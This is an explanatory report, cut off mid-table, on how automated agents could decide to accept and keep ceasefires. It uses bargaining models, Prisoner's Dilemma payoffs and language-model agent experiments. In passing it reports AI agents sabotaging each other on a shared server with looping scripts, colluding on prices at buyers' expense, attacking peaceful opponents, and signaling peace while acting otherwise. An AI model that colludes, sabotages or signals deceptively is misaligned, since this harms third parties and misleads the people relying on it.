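# How automated agents could recognize, accept and keep a ceasefire

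## What a ceasefire between automated agents involves

A ceasefire is an agreement by which opponents stop hostile acts, for a time or indefinitely, without settling their dispute. Armies have long made such agreements, and conflicts now also arise between computer programs. Two programs with incompatible instructions may delete each other's files, undercut each other's prices, or attack and defend the same network, and both may lose more than either gains. Whether they can stop depends partly on how much each would gain by stopping and partly on engineering, because a program that agrees to stop must also shut down everything it has started.

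### Ceasefire, surrender, armistice and settlement

"Ceasefire" has no fixed legal meaning. *Guidance on Mediation of Ceasefires* (2022), a handbook from UN DPPA, the United Nations department that supports peace talks, uses the word for a range of arrangements, including truces and armistices, and leaves the parties to work out what it entails for them. A typical agreement gives a purpose, a starting time, an area, a list of forbidden and permitted acts, and some way of checking compliance or at least of handling disputes. *Understanding Ceasefires* (Bara, Clayton and Rustad, 2021) defines a ceasefire more broadly, as any arrangement in which a party to a conflict commits to stop violence. This includes one-sided declarations, whereas under the narrower definition above, a one-sided halt is only an offer, which becomes a ceasefire if the opponent accepts it. *Understanding Ceasefires* also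 reports that armed parties declared more than 2,000 ceasefires between 1989 and 2020, and that about 70% of ceasefires have no provision for monitoring.

In a hypothetical case, two programs share a server that is short of memory. One keeps a shop's database running, and the other runs a long weather simulation for a different team. Each deletes the other's jobs to free memory.

If the simulation program removes its own jobs and leaves, it has surrendered, because it has stopped fighting and given up the contest. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), surrender in war is a unilateral act and always unconditional, because no agreement between the parties governs it. If both programs stop deleting jobs before it is settled who gets the memory, they have a ceasefire. In a peace settlement, the two teams would end the dispute by deciding how to divide the memory.

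An armistice is a more formal and usually broader suspension of fighting. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Cease-fire* entry uses the word only for a halt across the whole theater of war, usually with no end date, while the ICRC also allows for local armistices. Under either definition, the war legally continues. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius held that war during a truce is "not dead but sleeping", a phrase that Armed Groups and International Law's *Regulating ceasefires in the grey zone between war and peace* (2020) connects to the modern rules. One of those rules lets either side resume fighting at any time under an armistice of undefined length, provided it gives warning. Programs that act in milliseconds would need the warning period specified as a number.

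The difference between a ceasefire and a surrender matters for programs because a program usually fights for somebody else's goal and may have no authority to abandon it. A ceasefire requires less of the program because it leaves the claim intact for the people behind the program to pursue later.

### Agents, principals and policies

An agent here is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions toward a goal without step-by-step human instruction. Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva write in a 2025 essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that current agents can also plan their own course of action and deal with digital services, physical infrastructure and other agents over long periods. The principal is the person or organization on whose behalf the agent acts. For *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees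 and gave each a budget of $100. Its model Claude interviewed them about what they would buy and sell, and at what price, and agents then bargained for them. The employees were the principals, and the trades were real.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each situation. A programmer can write one by hand ("if another process takes more than half the memory, kill it"), but most of the agents relevant to this report learned theirs in one or both of two ways.

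The first is reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) gives the standard description for several agents, which consists of a set of world states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule for how their combined actions change the state, a limited observation and a reward for each agent, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Each agent aims to maximize the discounted sum of its rewards. It "prefers" a ceasefire only in the sense that its expected sum is higher with one. Developers often train agents by self-play, in which an agent plays against copies of itself and so faces an opponent of matching skill at every stage.

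The second route starts from a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. The model reads its instructions and the record so far, then writes a message or a command. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the record, and the model reads again. What such an agent can do depends heavily on what its developers connect to the loop. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) had email accounts, a chat server and storage that lasted between sessions. The model and its instructions together make up the agent's policy, so rewording the instructions can change how the agent behaves. The same input may also produce different actions at different times, according to the SIPRI paper. The two routes overlap, because developers also use reinforcement learning to train language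 models.

### Where agents fight

Automated agents have already come into conflict on shared computer systems. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three agents with incompatible instructions for one server sabotaged each other. Some runs ended by force and others in a truce. The evidence from cyber defense is thinner. A SIPRI essay describes a scenario in which one state's attacking agent learns that bolder attacks get it further into a network, the other state's defending agent learns that striking back works better than blocking, and the two escalate in response to each other. The scenario is plausible, but the essay reports no instance of it. A failure to stop could kill people in military operations, which the essay also names as a domain where conflicts between agents could affect international peace.

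A ceasefire between agents in a market benefits the agents that make it but can harm others. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game, all with the same wholesale cost and each instructed to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. This ended a price war at buyers' expense. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats conflict and collusion as separate failure modes, and the pricing game shows that ending conflict can lead to collusion.

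Games are where researchers have studied fighting agents longest, and they have mostly chosen games in which a ceasefire is pointless.

### When stopping can help both sides

A contest is zero-sum if one side's gain equals the other's loss. Suppose the two programs on the server, A and B, fight only over how to divide a fixed amount of computing time, and fighting uses up none of it. Each pair of numbers in the table gives A's payoff and then B's, measured in hours gained or lost relative to an even split.

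| | B stops | B fights |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0, 0 | −2, 2 |
| A fights | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

The two agents' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome. If both stop, each gets the same payoff as if both had fought, so neither has a reason to agree. Better terms for A do not help, since a ceasefire that gains A 1 loses B 1, and B then does better to keep fighting. No wording, mediator or guarantee can change this, because no agreement can make both agents better off than fighting.

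The table changes if deleted jobs have to start again and the restarts waste an hour for each program whenever both fight. The bottom right cell becomes −1, −1 and the other cells stay the same. Both programs now do better if both stop than if both fight. The contest has become mixed-motive, meaning that the sides' interests still conflict but some outcomes are better for both than others. The bargaining model of war also starts from the idea that fighting is a wasteful way to divide something.

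Most contests seem to be mixed-motive, meaning that the sides' interests partly conflict and partly overlap. According to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), pure conflict makes up only a small part of a standard classification of simple games and is probably rare in the real world too. Yet many of the best-known results in multi-agent research come from games of pure conflict, namely chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) reports that mixed-motive test environments still get less systematic coverage than cooperative and competitive ones. An agent trained only on zero-sum games has had no chance to learn that a deal can benefit both sides.

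The reward determines whether a contest between learning agents is zero-sum. Under the definitions in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, agents are pure adversaries if their rewards always sum to zero. A developer who scores the database program by its lead over the simulation program, instead of by the work it gets done, therefore rules out a ceasefire from the start, because the hours both programs waste cancel out of the score.

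### The Prisoner's Dilemma

That both sides would gain by stopping does not mean that either will stop. The altered server table is an instance of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation around 1950. Its usual payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, which the Axelrod documentation's *Background to Axelrod’s Tournament*, a guide to software for simulating the game, traces to the original scoring of the political scientist Robert Axelrod. In terms of fighting and stopping they look like this:

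| | B stops | B fights |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A fights | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If agents A and B keep fighting, each gets 1, and if both observe a ceasefire, each gets 3. If only one stops, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. A does better by fighting whatever B does, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if B stops and 1 instead of 0 if B fights. The same holds for B, so both fight and end up with 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that this argument requires each player to know only its own payoffs. Better information about the opponent would therefore not be enough to end the fight.

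Repeated encounters can give agents a reason to keep a ceasefire, because an agent that attacks today can lose the ceasefire tomorrow. How much this threat matters to an agent depends on its discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 by which it multiplies a payoff for each round it has to wait. With γ at 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 2.7 now. γ can represent either the agent's impatience or the chance that there will be another round. The mathematician John Nash noted in the early 1950s that these two interpretations are equivalent.

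Suppose B stops for as long as A does, but fights forever after a single attack. If A keeps the ceasefire, it gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − γ) in total, where γ is the discount factor per round. If A attacks, it gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). The two totals are equal at γ = ½, and the ceasefire is worth more above that. At γ = 0.9, keeping the ceasefire is worth 30 and attacking is worth 14. At γ = 0.2, the totals are 3.75 and 5.25, so A attacks. If the agents took turns attacking each other, each would alternate between 5 and 0, for an average of 2.5 per round, which is less than the 3 from the ceasefire.

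Repetition makes a ceasefire possible, but it does not give two agents already at war a way to reach one. Endless fighting is also stable, because fighting is the best reply to an opponent that always fights, at any discount factor. And if both agents know which round is the last, nothing protects the ceasefire in that round, so nothing protects it in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Flood and Dresher's human players, however, knew they had a hundred rounds and did not fight throughout.

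The table also makes stopping look like a single move. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) stresses that real dilemmas unfold over time as circumstances change, so cooperating or defecting describes a whole policy rather than a single action. A program on a server can't stop in one move, because it has running processes, scheduled tasks and passwords it has changed, and it can observe its opponent only in part.

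### Six steps to a ceasefire

An agent goes through six steps to get from war to a lasting ceasefire, and failure at any one of them can undo success at the others.

1. Judge whether stopping pays. The database program may count the jobs it has saved by fighting and leave out the hours it spends on restarts, and so fight on at a loss.
2. Signal a sincere wish to stop. A message that reads "I will stop if you do" costs a liar nothing to send, so the simulation program may reasonably ignore it even when it is true.
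3. Recognize the other side's offer. An agent may stand to gain from peace and still miss the offer, because its opponent wrote it to a log file that the agent never opens.
4. Commit. Both programs may do better under a ceasefire, yet the deal collapses because one of them could seize all the memory as soon as the other removed its defenses.
5. Halt everything. An agent can accept in good faith while a script it launched an hour ago goes on killing the opponent's processes; the agents in Anthropic's server experiment wrote scripts of just this kind, which ran on a loop.
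6. Keep the ceasefire through accidents. An administrator restarts the machine, a job dies, and the program that owned it takes this for an attack and retaliates.

Small failure rates add up over a sequence like this. An agent with a 90% chance of completing each step would complete all six only about 53% of the time if the steps were independent. In practice, they are unlikely to be. For example, an agent that can show it controls all its own processes makes its offers easier to believe. UN DPPA similarly observes that a local ceasefire can demonstrate a party's command over its forces. Human experience suggests that the last step is never quite finished. Bara, Clayton and Rustad write that violence rarely stops when the parties declare a ceasefire, and that a ceasefire can survive a good deal of violence if the parties manage it.

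## Deciding when a ceasefire is better than fighting on

An agent has reason to accept a ceasefire if it expects to do better by stopping than by fighting on. Its continuation value is what it expects to get from now on if it keeps fighting. The value of stopping is harder to work out, because a ceasefire leaves the dispute open and its worth depends on what happens afterward. Political scientists have studied the same choice in wars between states. According to Lake and Wan's *Paradigm Shift* (2025), the field has come to see war since the mid-1990s as a failure of bargaining that leaves everyone worse off than agreements they might have reached without fighting.

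### The bargaining range

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) sets out the standard model. Two sides dispute a prize. If they fight, one of them wins all of it, and both suffer losses from the fighting whatever the result. Suppose the two programs from the earlier example, A and B, are fighting over server memory worth 100 to each of them. A has a 0.6 chance of winning. In the fight, A would lose work worth 10 and B would lose work worth 15.

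By fighting, A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25. A therefore gains from any deal that gives it more than 50. B gains from any deal that leaves it more than 25, which means that A gets less than 75. Both sides prefer any share for A between 50 and 75 to fighting, and this set of settlements is the bargaining range. If the whole prize counts as 1, the range is

p − c_A < x < p + c_B

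where x is A's share, p is A's chance of winning, and c_A and c_B are the two sides' costs. A's strength determines where the range lies, while the costs determine how wide it is. If A's chance were 0.3, the range would run from 20 to 45, which is just as wide.

Fearon's result assumes that there is a true probability that A would win, that neither side enjoys gambling, and that the sides can divide the prize finely enough. The last assumption seems safe for many disputes between programs. For example, Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists the allocation of computing power as something AI systems might bargain over, and computing power is easy to divide. Some prizes are harder to divide, such as exclusive control of a file, but Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the sides could draw lots. If A has a 0.6 chance of winning the file,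 the draw is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is more than either would expect from fighting. The difficulty is getting the loser to accept the result. Powell concludes that, broadly, rational opponents fight because they lack information about each other or because they cannot commit to a deal.

### How fighting brings beliefs together

Neither side knows the true probability, so each uses its own estimate. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.8, while B puts A's chance at 0.4. A then wants at least 70, which is 80 minus its costs, and B will concede at most 55, which is 40 plus its costs, so no deal satisfies both. If the estimates move to 0.7 and 0.5, A wants at least 60 and B will concede up to 65, so both would accept any share for A from 60 to 65. With these costs, a deal exists whenever the two estimates differ by less than 0.25.

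According to Fearon, A and B can't simply tell each other how strong they are, because each side gets better terms by appearing stronger than it is, so neither has reason to believe the other. Proving its strength can also weaken a side. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely. A program that has found a security hole in its opponent's defenses has the same problem, because revealing the hole would let the opponent close it.

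Fighting can supply information that talk does not. *Bargaining and War* (Wagner, 2000) observes that nearly all wars end because the sides agree to stop while still able to fight, and it therefore treats fighting as part of bargaining. In the model from *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev, 2003), the two sides take turns making offers, and each time one rejects an offer, they fight a battle over a single objective. The war ends when they agree or when one side has lost every objective. One side starts out unsure how likely it is to win each battle. It learns from the results, which its opponent can't manipulate, and from the opponent's offers, which can mislead.

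According to Slantchev's principle of convergence, two sides can settle once their expectations are close enough that they no longer learn anything useful from fighting. They only need to agree roughly on how likely each outcome is, not on who would win, so a side can accept a deal without believing that it is beaten.

A small calculation shows how an agent could learn in this way. Suppose A is 80% sure that B is weak. If B is weak, A wins 70% of clashes and has a 0.9 chance of winning the whole contest. If B is strong, A wins 40% of clashes and has a 0.4 chance of winning the contest. A's overall estimate of its chance is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. A then loses four clashes out of five, which is about nine times as likely if B is strong than if B is weak. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, A should now be only about 30% sure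 that B is weak, and its estimate of its overall chance drops to about 0.55. A will now accept 45 where it used to demand 70, and B, which knew all along that A's chance was 0.4, will still concede up to 55. This calculation leaves out the ground A lost in those clashes, which would lower its chance further.

In Slantchev's model, offers carry more information than the fighting does, because a weak opponent accepts terms that a strong one would refuse. In a related 2002 model by Darren Filson and Suzanne Werner, which Slantchev summarizes, the uninformed side makes larger and larger offers, and a weaker opponent accepts sooner. An agent that counts clashes but ignores messages would miss much of this evidence about its opponent's strength.

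Learning may not work so smoothly. Fearon (2007), in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, considers a government that makes offers to rebels and can't commit to leave an offer standing. Rebels who accept reveal that they are weak, and the government can then cut its offer, so weak rebels have reason to keep fighting and say nothing. Langlois and Langlois (2011), in *Does the Principle of Convergence Really Hold?*, object to the assumption that the two sides take turns making offers. If an agent has to wait a fixed time before it can make a counteroffer, taking losses meanwhile, it has a reason to accept a decent offer now. This reason disappears when both sides can bargain at any moment. In their continuous-time model, the rivals hold to extreme demands until they have fought much of the war. Programs that exchange messages within milliseconds seem closer to this model than to Slantchev's,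 unless their designers impose fixed rounds.

Learning also can't explain why some wars last so long. Powell notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually knew each other well. Sometimes better information even starts a war. Britain grew more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted.

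### The hurting stalemate

The two sides can reach a deal without agreeing on the odds if fighting is costly enough. In the example where A's estimate is 0.8 and B's is 0.4, suppose A's cost of fighting rises from 10 to 20 and B's from 15 to 25. A now wants at least 60 and B will concede up to 65, so a deal is possible.

This is close to what the political scientist I. William Zartman calls a mutually hurting stalemate. According to Zartman, opponents become ready to negotiate when both see that they can't win by escalating, both find the deadlock painful, and both see a possible way out. Their readiness therefore depends on what they perceive. The weather simulation program may be losing half its work to a stalemate, but if it never measures that loss, the stalemate will not affect its decision.

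Zartman's idea of a hurting stalemate is hard to use as a guide to action because it is much easier to tell after a ceasefire than before it that the stalemate had hurt enough. Zartman also recognized that pain can make people fight harder. An agent does better to measure the losses directly and weigh them when comparing a ceasefire with fighting on than to wait for damage to reach a fixed threshold.

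### When a pause is worse than war

Now suppose both sides know all the odds and costs, so disagreement about them can't be keeping the two sides fighting. A's chance of winning is 0.6 today, but a pause would cut it to 0.3, perhaps because B would use the time to make backups and close a security hole. After the pause, A could expect only 30 − 10 = 20 from fighting, and B would concede at most 30 + 15 = 45.

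| What happens | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| They settle now and both keep the deal | 50 to 75 | 25 to 50 |
| They fight now | 50 | 25 |
| They pause, then settle | 20 to 45 | 55 to 80 |
| They pause, then fight | 20 | 55 |

A refuses a pause because it would be worse for A than either war or a lasting settlement. B might promise A a share of 60 in return for the pause, and both would be better off than at war if B kept its word. But after the pause, B could expect 55 from fighting and only 40 from keeping the promise, and A can foresee this. The deal fails, though both want it, because one of them will later gain by breaking it. This is called a commitment problem, and here it leads a well-informed agent to turn down a ceasefire.

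The general condition follows from the formula for the bargaining range. If p′ is A's chance of winning after the pause, A should refuse when what it can get by fighting now, p − c_A, is more than the most B will concede later, p′ + c_B. Rearranged, this says that A should refuse when

p − p′ > c_A + c_B

that is, when the pause shifts the odds by more than the two sides' combined costs. In the example, the shift is 0.30 and the costs come to 0.25. If the pause cut A's chance only to 0.4, B would later concede up to 55, and A might come out ahead by waiting.

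Powell derives a similar condition for sides that divide a continuing stream of benefits. Bargaining breaks down if the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus, which is what is left after each side has received what it could secure by fighting. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize, a declining side that cares enough about the future will attack when the shift exceeds 0.25.

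An advantage from striking first causes the same problem. Fearon replaces the single probability p with A's chance of winning if it attacks first and its chance if B does. If these are 0.75 and 0.45, A must get at least 65 to prefer peace, but B will attack rather than concede more than 60, so no peaceful division will stop both from attacking. With a smaller advantage, such as 0.65 and 0.55, any division that gives A between 55 and 70 is stable.

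Fearon compares the first case, a first-strike advantage, to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel but can't trust each other not to shoot from behind. Repeated encounters can support cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they don't help here because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages had often been large enough to cause wars on their own. They may matter more between programs, since one command can sometimes lock an opponent out of a system permanently.

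History suggests that the commitment problem matters at least as much as misjudged odds. In *How Wars End* (2009), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined more than twenty decisions about whether to end a war. Bad news from the battlefield often failed to lower a side's demands if it feared that its enemy would break any agreement. Britain, for example, refused to seek terms from Germany after the fall of France in 1940. These are selected cases from a handful of wars, so they can't show how often each cause operates.

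### Why ceasefires can prolong a conflict

Even a pause that does not change the odds may delay a settlement. *Reasons for Peace*, an undated working paper by Ramos-Mercado, models two combatants who know each other's strength but not each other's character. Each has a small chance of being obstinate, meaning that it demands everything and never gives in. An ordinary combatant gains by imitating an obstinate one, because an opponent who becomes convinced will concede. Each side therefore holds out and hopes that the other will give in first. The longer neither does, the more each suspects that the other really is obstinate. This is a reputational model of bargaining, since each side is protecting its reputation for never yielding.

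The more the two sides lose by holding out, the faster they concede. Suppose A gains 20 if B concedes and loses 2 for each hour of fighting. Holding out for another hour is worthwhile for A if B has at least a 10% chance of conceding in that hour. If a pause lowers the hourly loss to 0.5, a 2.5% chance is enough. In the model's equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behavior, each side concedes at a rate that just offsets the other's loss from waiting. Concessions therefore come about a quarter as fast during the pause. The model still counts some loss from waiting during a pause because talks can break down, leaving the two sides to fight it out with no way to negotiate.

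The weaker combatant sometimes prevents a war by conceding at the start, but this too becomes less likely if both sides expect long pauses. Ramos-Mercado concludes that any policy meant to reduce the time combatants spend fighting makes war more likely and can be expected to prolong it.

The evidence for this is weaker than the mathematics. In data on 92 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003, Ramos-Mercado finds that a day of paused fighting is associated with more fighting later and a longer war. But stubborn opponents may be the ones who pause most often. Estimates that use changes in countries' populations and industrial resources to separate cause from correlation point in the same direction, but they are so much larger that they are hard to trust. The result for days that combine a pause with negotiation, the case closest to the model, is not statistically significant. The paper also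 describes its findings on negotiation inconsistently.

The model is more useful for warning a system's operator than for advising an agent already at war. An operator who automatically suspends every fight between programs reduces the harm a program suffers by refusing to give in. Even so, a longer conflict with long pauses may do less damage than a short one without any.

### An acceptance rule

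An agent can put these considerations into one comparison. It should accept a ceasefire if

g + s·x + (1 − s)(p′W − c′) > pW − c

The right-hand side is the agent's continuation value. The left-hand side is what the agent gains from the pause itself, plus its expected payoff from what follows, either a settlement or more fighting. An agent that discounts later payoffs should also discount whatever comes after the pause.

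| Symbol | What it stands for | Where the database program could get an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| W | value of the whole prize | its principal's instructions |
| p | chance of winning if it fights on | results of recent clashes and the opponent's offers |
| c | its own cost of fighting from now on | hours lost to restarts |
| g | net gain from the pause itself | work it can finish in peace, plus anything the opponent hands over in advance |
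| s | chance that a settlement follows | the opponent's record and any deadline for talks |
| x | its expected share in a settlement | the bargaining range after the pause |
| p′, c′ | chance and cost if fighting resumes | what each side could repair, learn or install meanwhile |

Suppose again that A's continuation value is 50. The pause is worth 3 to A and would lower its chance of winning only slightly, to 0.55, while its costs would stay at 10. A expects a 0.7 chance of a settlement that gives it a share of 60. The left-hand side is then 3 + 42 + 13.5 = 58.5, which is more than 50, so A should accept.

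If the pause would cut A's chance to 0.3, A should refuse, but it will reach that answer only if it also revises x, its expected share. B will concede no more than 45 by then, so the total is at most 3 + 31.5 + 6 = 40.5. If A keeps x at 60, it gets 3 + 42 + 6 = 51 and wrongly accepts.

The agent should redo the calculation after every clash and every offer. It can update p by Bayes' rule, as in the earlier example, and read c from its own logs. It should leave hours it has already lost out of c, because neither fighting nor stopping will recover them. p′ is the hardest to estimate, since it depends on what the opponent does out of sight. A cautious agent would assume that its opponent will use the pause well and attack at the best moment. But an agent that always sets p′ to zero, the worst case, will refuse nearly every ceasefire offered while it is ahead.

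Refusal makes sense when a pause would move the odds too far against the agent or leave it open to a first strike it could not survive. It also makes sense when the opponent will never settle, unless the agent gains enough from the pause itself. An agent that refuses one offer can still make a counteroffer. If A's chance would fall by 0.01 for every minute of the pause, 30 minutes would be too long, but after 20 minutes B would still concede up to 55. A could propose the 20-minute pause or ask B to hand over something first.

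This is a rule for entering a ceasefire. An agent that kept applying it afterward would attack as soon as the odds turned in its favor, and an opponent that knew this would be right to refuse the ceasefire. A later section covers how to make an agent keep its promise even when the odds favor attacking.

### How well the model fits machines

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton applies Fearon's reasoning to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities. Clifton argues that intelligence alone would not prevent wasteful conflict, because capable agents can still have private information, lack the means to commit, or make incompatible demands when neither knows what the other has committed to. The reasoning requires only that an agent compare expected payoffs, so it should apply to simpler programs too, although their payoff estimates come from different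 sources.

The costs are the most doubtful part. A program doesn't tire of a war as soldiers do, or face voters who turn against it. If its objective leaves out the cost of fighting, c is zero for that agent, even though somebody still bears the cost of the electricity and the lost work. Fearon sets aside human wars in which leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the costs, but with automated agents this could easily be the normal case. If A ignores its costs of 10, it will turn down a share of 55, although the deal would leave its principal 5 better off than fighting. If B ignores its costs as well, the bargaining range shrinks from 50–75 to the single point 60, where neither agent gains anything by stopping.

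Having no audience to punish it for a defeat can also help an automated agent decide when to stop fighting. A leader who expects prison or exile after a defeat may fight on in the hope of a reversal, but a program has no such reason unless its designers give it one.

Objectives that reward harm to the opponent narrow the range from both ends. If A and B each count half of the other's payoff as a loss to themselves, the range runs from about 58 to 67 instead of from 50 to 75. If each counts all of the other's payoff as a loss, the contest becomes zero-sum and the range shrinks to a single point, 62.5. Clifton warns that training can produce this kind of spite when it selects agents for doing better than their opponents, since an agent can then improve its relative score by sacrificing some of its own payoff to hurt a rival.

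An objective that rewards only victory leaves no bargaining range. If A scores 1 for holding all the memory and 0 otherwise, a share of 99 is worth nothing to it, while fighting gives it a 0.6 chance of scoring 1. Drawing lots for the whole prize would help only if at least one side's objective also counted losses from fighting. An agent like this is the obstinate combatant of the reputational model, and its opponent should expect no settlement from it. But a refusal alone doesn't show that an agent has this objective. Language-model agents refused ceasefires in Age of LLM, a strategy game described in a later section, and an agent may refuse because of its reward, its estimate of the odds or an expectation that a pause would harm it.

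We also don't know whether programs would agree on the odds more easily than governments do. Two copies of the same model with the same logs might well reach similar estimates. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton study agents that can reveal private information on the condition that the other side commits to a certain deal. This mechanism, which Russia and Japan lacked in 1904, would let agents learn about each other without fighting. But it requires them to inspect each other, and opponents on a shared server usually can't.

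Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), which is about conflict between AI and people, is more pessimistic. It argues that AI capabilities are hard to measure, which makes disagreement about the odds more likely, and that they can jump suddenly, which makes deals harder to trust. Both points seem to apply to fights between agents too. A government needs months or years to rebuild an army during a ceasefire, but a principal can replace an agent's underlying model in minutes, so a very short pause would be enough for an opponent's chances to fall from 0.6 to 0.3.

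## Signaling a sincere wish to stop

An agent that has decided to accept a ceasefire still has to convince its opponent that it will stop. This is hard because an insincere agent also gains from being believed, since an opponent that lowers its guard is easier to attack.

### When a message is enough

Economists call a message such as "I will stop if you do" cheap talk, because sending it does not affect the sender's payoff or bind anyone. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cheap talk should not change what either player does. Whatever the sender plans to do, it gets more if its opponent stops, so sincere and insincere senders have the same reason to send the message. The receiver does better by attacking, even if it believes the message.

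Messages have a better chance when neither side wants to attack a peaceful opponent, as in this game, which theorists call a stag hunt:

| | B stops | B fights |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| A fights | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each agent now wants to do whatever the other does, so A should stop if it thinks B is more likely than not to stop. Fear can still start a fight through a spiral that the economist Thomas Schelling described in 1960 and that *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) analyzes. If 5% of programs always attack, that may be enough to make the most cautious programs attack first. If those are another 10%, the risk of attack rises to 15%, which may lead less cautious programs to attack too. Under some conditions, the spiral makes conflict certain even though nearly all the programs prefer peace.

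The game theorist Robert Aumann doubted that talk could help even in a stag hunt. An agent that intends to fight gets 1 instead of 0 if its opponent stops, so it too will promise peace. Baliga and Sjöström answered this objection with a model in which the most peaceful and the most aggressive players all send a friendly message, because they mainly want the opponent to hold back. Players in between care most about matching what the opponent does, so they send a hostile message, which makes a fight more likely but removes doubt about what the opponent will do. A friendly message never proves that its sender is peaceful, but if players who always attack are rare enough, talk can cut the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero. Talk does not help when striking first brings a large advantage or when false alarms start the fighting.

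### Talk between language-model agents

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) tested whether talking makes language-model agents less likely to attack. In each period, two agents chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ended the game. The prompt ranked the outcomes as in the Prisoner's Dilemma but gave no numbers. The agents did not know that games were limited to ten periods. In one version, they could post nonbinding messages to a shared log. Each of four models played 20 games with the log and 20 without it. Attacks ended 52 of the 80 games without the log (65%) and 34 of the 80 with it (42.5%).

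| Model | Games ending in an attack, no messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 0% |

Attacks fell from 52 without the log to 34 with it, but all except one in each case came in the first period, before agents could read each other's messages. This timing suggests that simply learning they could talk made the agents more peaceful, perhaps because they expected to coordinate later or because the prompt sounded more cooperative. Chupilkin instead credits the drop to signaling and reciprocity.

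With the log, the number of games in which both agents attacked at once fell from 27 to 7, but one-sided attacks did not become rarer. One agent attacked a peaceful opponent in 25 games without the log and in 27 games with it. Some GPT-5 agents used the log to propose a rule that neither side would attack without announcing it one round ahead, while others used it to announce that they were attacking.

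The experiment has other limits for judging ceasefires. It used one basic prompt, and because the first attack ended the game, it tested whether agents avoid a fight but not whether they can end one. Talk is only one influence on whether agents attack. When Chupilkin ran the game without messages and told the agents there would be exactly ten periods, every game ended in an attack. Language-model agents in simulated nuclear crises have also signaled one thing and done another, as a later section describes.

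### Why an offer can look like weakness

Offering to stop can make an agent's position worse. *Words of War* (Min, 2025) finds that on about 83% of the days in wars between states, the two sides did not negotiate. One reason is that a side asking for talks may seem to be losing the will to fight, which encourages its enemy to fight harder. In December 1877, three days after losing the fortress town of Plevna to Russia, the Ottoman government sent other states a circular saying that both sides could now accept peace "without affecting their dignity." Five days later it sent another to deny that it was approaching them as a defeated state. Russian forces reached Constantinople by the end of January, and the Ottomans had to accept harsh terms.

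Mastro argues in *The Costs of Conversation* that leaders weigh whether the enemy will see an offer as weakness and how the enemy might change its strategy in response. An automated agent's opponent could also see an offer as weakness. Suppose agent B thinks agent A is equally likely to be weak or strong, and that weak agents offer a truce 60% of the time and strong ones 20%. When A makes an offer, B should raise its estimate that A is weak from 50% to 75%, and it may then demand more or attack harder.

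An agent should include this risk when it decides whether to make an offer. In the earlier example, a ceasefire was worth 58.5 to A and fighting on was worth 50, a gain of 8.5. If a rejected offer would encourage B and leave A worse off by 5, and B has a 30% chance of accepting, A can expect to lose about 1 by making the offer. If the chance is 50%, A can expect to gain about 1.75.

A designer can prevent an agent's ceasefire offers from revealing its strength by making it repeat the same offer every ten minutes from the start of a conflict, whether it is winning or losing. Governments rarely use this method. It works only if the opponent knows the agent is following this rule, and it does not show whether the agent is sincere.

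### Paying to be believed

A costly signal is an act that shows sincerity because an insincere sender would lose more by sending it than it would gain. Suppose a sincere agent gains 20 from a truce, while a deceiver gains 12 by getting its opponent to stop and then attacking. Suppose also that the opponent will stop only if it sees the signal.

| Cost of the signal | Sincere agent's net gain | Deceiver's net gain | Who sends it |
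|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2 | Both |
| 15 | 5 | −3 | Only the sincere agent |
| 25 | −5 | −13 | Neither |

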